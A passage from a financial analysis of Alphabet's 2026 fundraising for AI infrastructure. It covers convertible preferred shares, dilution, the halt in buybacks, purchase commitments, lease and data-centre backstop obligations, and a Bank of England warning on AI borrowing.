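In return for the higher income, holders give up part of any rise in the share price. Each preferred share has a face value of $1,000, but Alphabet sold them in slices of $50. The table shows what a preferred share linked to Class A converts into at different share prices.

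| Class A price in 2029 | Ordinary shares received | Their value |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 2.816 | $704 |
| $355 | 2.816 | $1,000 |
| $400 | 2.5 | $1,000 |
| $500 | 2.252 | $1,126 |

Holders also collect about $184 in dividends by then. They bear all of any loss below $355, gain nothing from a rise between $355 and $444, and share in the gains above $444. The arrangement appeals to Alphabet because it never has to repay the $19 billion in cash. The dividends cost it about $1.2 billion a year, which it can also pay in shares.

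Alphabet also paid banks $1 billion for capped calls, which are options on its own shares. If the share price is higher in 2029, the options entitle Alphabet to receive some shares, partly offsetting the new ones it has to issue. This protection stops growing once the price is 50% above its June level.

The last part of Alphabet's $80 billion equity raise is an "at-the-market" programme, in which the company sells new shares on the stock exchange in small amounts at that day's market price. Alphabet planned to start these sales in the third quarter (Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026)). According to Chowdhry's *Alphabet Raises $80 Billion To Expand AI Infrastructure And Compute Capacity*, Alphabet linked about $30 billion of the proceeds to taxes on employees' shares.

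Alphabet spent $12.1 billion of cash on its employees' share awards in the first half of 2026. Covering the tax on those awards by selling shares, instead of paying it in cash, could free a lot of money for other uses, including data centres. Suppose a company owes an employee 100 shares, and she owes tax worth 40 of them. The company can give her 60 shares and either pay the tax from its own cash or sell the other 40 on the market to cover it. The second method saves the company's cash but creates 100 new shares instead of 60.

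Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, almost certainly through this programme. That would leave up to $27.6 billion still to sell, at a much lower price than in June if the shares don't recover.

### From buying shares back to issuing them

Issuing new shares causes *dilution*, which means that each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. For example, a company with 100 shares and a yearly profit of $1,000 earns $10 a share. It then raises $2,000 by selling 10 new shares at $200 each. If it earns nothing on that money, profit per share falls to $9.09. If it earns 5%, profit rises to $1,100, and profit per share stays at $10 across the 110 shares. A return above 5% raises profit per share.

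Alphabet had about 12.1 billion shares before the June sale. The ordinary shares it sold to the public and Berkshire added 0.7%, and the preferred shares will add at most 55 million shares in 2029, or 0.45%. Selling all $40 billion of the gradual programme at October's closing price would add another 141 million. Together, these would add about 280 million shares, or 2.3%. Profit would have to rise by the same percentage to keep profit per share unchanged, which is about $3.8 billion a year at the third quarter's rate of operating profit. This cost is small for raising up to $90 billion because investors were paying a high price for each dollar of Alphabet's profit.

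The end of buybacks is a bigger change. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion on its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first nine months of 2026, although it still had board approval to buy another $69.5 billion. Buybacks had more than offset the shares Alphabet gives its employees, so its share count fell by 1% in 2025. It then rose by 1.2% in the first half of 2026.

### What the new money paid for

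In February, Oreskovic overstated Alphabet's need to borrow by writing that the cost of data centres was forcing companies like it to do so. Alphabet's cash flow statement for the first half of 2026 shows where the money came from and where it went, in billions of dollars.

| Cash in | | Cash out | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 84.9 | Capital expenditure | 80.6 |
| New debt | 56.2 | Acquisitions, mainly Wiz and Intersect | 33.7 |
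| Ordinary shares | 30.5 | Stakes in private companies, net | 20.4 |
| Preferred shares | 19.1 | Employees' share awards | 12.1 |
| Stakes sold in subsidiaries | 3.8 | Dividends and debt repaid | 10.5 |
| | | Marketable securities, net, and other | 12.0 |
| | | Added to cash | 25.2 |

Alphabet's operations brought in slightly more cash than it spent on capex in those six months. It could have covered that capex without new debt or shares, but buying Wiz and Intersect and investing in private companies would then have used up much of its savings. It was also preparing for a much more expensive second half and for 2027. Raising money while investors are eager is sensible because the market can worsen before a company needs the cash, as the October fall in the share price shows.

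### Promises that are not debt

Alphabet's third-quarter filing lists three large kinds of obligation outside its capex figures (Rijo). All three grew quickly. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Obligation | End of June | End of September | Alphabet has to pay when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | 811.0 | 924.4 | The supplier delivers |
| Leases not yet begun | 85.2 | 130.5 | It gets the use of the building, and then over the lease |
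| Backstops and guarantees | 75.5 | 98.5 | Another company fails to pay |

These obligations total $1.15 trillion, around nine times Alphabet's debt. But that total includes both payments Alphabet expects to make and payments it hopes to avoid, and much of the money is for things it has not yet received.

**Purchase commitments** are contracts to buy equipment, parts, electricity and content. Most are long-term supply agreements that reserve factory capacity for data-centre equipment and for the parts in products Alphabet sells. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an article in the newsletter Second Order, reports that the supply agreements run until 2032. The electricity contracts run as late as 2054 and generally require Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it doesn't use it.

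Alphabet's total spending commitments had risen by nearly $500 billion between March and June, according to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元*, a Chinese report citing Bloomberg. Some of the increase after June may come from a change in counting. In June, Alphabet said it counted only the minimum amounts in contracts with variable terms, but Sean reports that the September figure for long-term contracts uses the maximum. Meta and Amazon use different counting rules, so Alphabet's figure can't be compared directly with Meta's $454.5 billion.

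Purchase commitments shouldn't be added to debt, because a borrower has already received the money it owes, while Alphabet has yet to receive most of the machines and won't pay if a supplier doesn't deliver. Adding the commitments to the capex forecast would count some spending twice, since the price of a server moves from commitments to capex when the server arrives and Alphabet pays for it. Other purchases become TPU systems that customers have agreed to buy, so some of the commitments will bring in revenue soon after Alphabet pays.

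Alphabet's commitments leave it much less room than before to put up buildings first and order the servers later. About $213 billion falls due within 12 months. If the remaining $711 billion were spread evenly until the end of 2031, it would come to $167 billion a year, slightly more than all of Alphabet's operating cash flow in 2025. The real figure should be somewhat lower, because some contracts last longer and Alphabet may not buy the maximum. The backlog of $567.7 billion in promised customer spending covers about 61% of the commitments, though Alphabet also needs equipment for Search and Gemini, which have almost no backlog.

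Alphabet has agreed to rent data centres and energy infrastructure, most of which isn't ready yet. The leases start between 2026 and 2031 and last from one to 26 years. Once a lease begins, Alphabet will record a liability for it that is smaller than the total rent.

The $130.5 billion is the sum of all the rent payments, which is larger than the equivalent debt, just as the sum of all the payments on a mortgage is much larger than the loan. If Alphabet paid the rent evenly over 15 years and the interest rate were 4%, for example, the leases would be equivalent to about $97 billion of debt on the day they started. Of the three obligations, the leases most resemble borrowing, because Alphabet would owe the rent even if it had no use for the buildings.

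A developer building a data centre usually borrows the money, and its lenders want evidence that the tenant can pay rent for ten years or more. Many AI companies are too young or unprofitable to convince them, so Alphabet provides a backstop, which is a promise to pay if the tenant doesn't. Alphabet's backstops and guarantees total $98.5 billion. They consist of $48.0 billion of signed data centre backstops, $27.7 billion of backstops it has agreed to provide later, and $22.8 billion of guarantees that mainly help energy companies order equipment with long delivery times (Sean 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). About $10 billion of the future backstops is for Crux AI, the company that rents out Google's TPUs.

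If a tenant defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease and use the data centre itself or rent it to someone else. During a shortage of computing capacity, Alphabet might lose nothing by this, or even welcome it. At the end of June, Alphabet valued its likely losses and other costs on $43.8 billion of signed backstops at $815 million, less than 2%.

That valuation is reasonable if tenants default for unrelated reasons, but much less reassuring if they default together because demand for AI has fallen. Alphabet would then be taking over data centres when it had too many. The valuation also relies on Alphabet's own estimates of how likely each default is, which outsiders can't check because, as Sean notes, Alphabet doesn't name the tenants.

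By June, Alphabet had also agreed to invest up to $20 billion in a private company by 2030 if that company met certain operational and financial targets. The table does not include this commitment.

### Could Alphabet pay?

Alphabet had $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June, more than twice its debt. Its third-quarter operating profit was about $162 billion at an annual rate. Lenders evidently considered the company very safe, since they accepted a small premium on the 100-year bond.

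The cash figure rose by $116 billion in six months, but only about $35 billion of that came from cash Alphabet added to its accounts or spent on securities. Most of the other $80 billion or so was probably shares Alphabet already owned, such as its stake in SpaceX, that could now be traded on the stock market. Alphabet could sell those shares, but a large sale might push down the price, and they could lose value in the same downturn that made Alphabet need the money.

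Alphabet could afford even a bad outcome on its guarantees. If every tenant covered by the signed guarantees defaulted, and Alphabet paid the full $48 billion over ten years and recovered nothing from new tenants, the cost would be $4.8 billion a year, about 3% of its current operating profit.

The purchase commitments are a more serious burden. If Alphabet's operating cash flow fell by a third, from its recent level of $180 billion a year to $120 billion, while it still had to pay suppliers $167 billion a year, it would be short by $47 billion a year before paying dividends. The actual gap would be slightly smaller, because operating cash flow is already net of some of these purchases, such as electricity. Alphabet could cover the gap from savings for about five years, or three if it couldn't sell the $80 billion of shares. It would be in no danger of failing quickly, but its shareholders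 could go without buybacks for a long time while it paid for machines it didn't need.

### The Bank of England's warning

In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI earning the profits investors expected.

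Alphabet's bond sales of about $80 billion in nine months equal more than a quarter of the Bank's $300 billion figure for this borrowing. But the bonds are simple, transparent loans to a very profitable company, with published interest rates and repayment dates. The insurers and pension funds that hold them could lose money if interest rates rise, but Alphabet is unlikely to default.

The Bank's description fits the guarantees much better. Alphabet can end up guaranteeing the lease of an AI company that it already supplies and partly owns, and the developer's lenders rely on that guarantee. If the AI company failed, Alphabet might have to take over the lease on top of its losses as a supplier and investor. It would still have to buy the chips it had ordered to serve that company.

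Alphabet's involvement probably makes such a failure less dangerous for the rest of the financial system. A bank that has lent to a developer can collect from Alphabet, which earns more than $100 billion a year, instead of depending on a young company with no profits. Alphabet's shareholders would then take most of the loss. They include anyone who owns a fund that tracks the American stock market, so a large loss would still reach many people who never chose to invest in AI.
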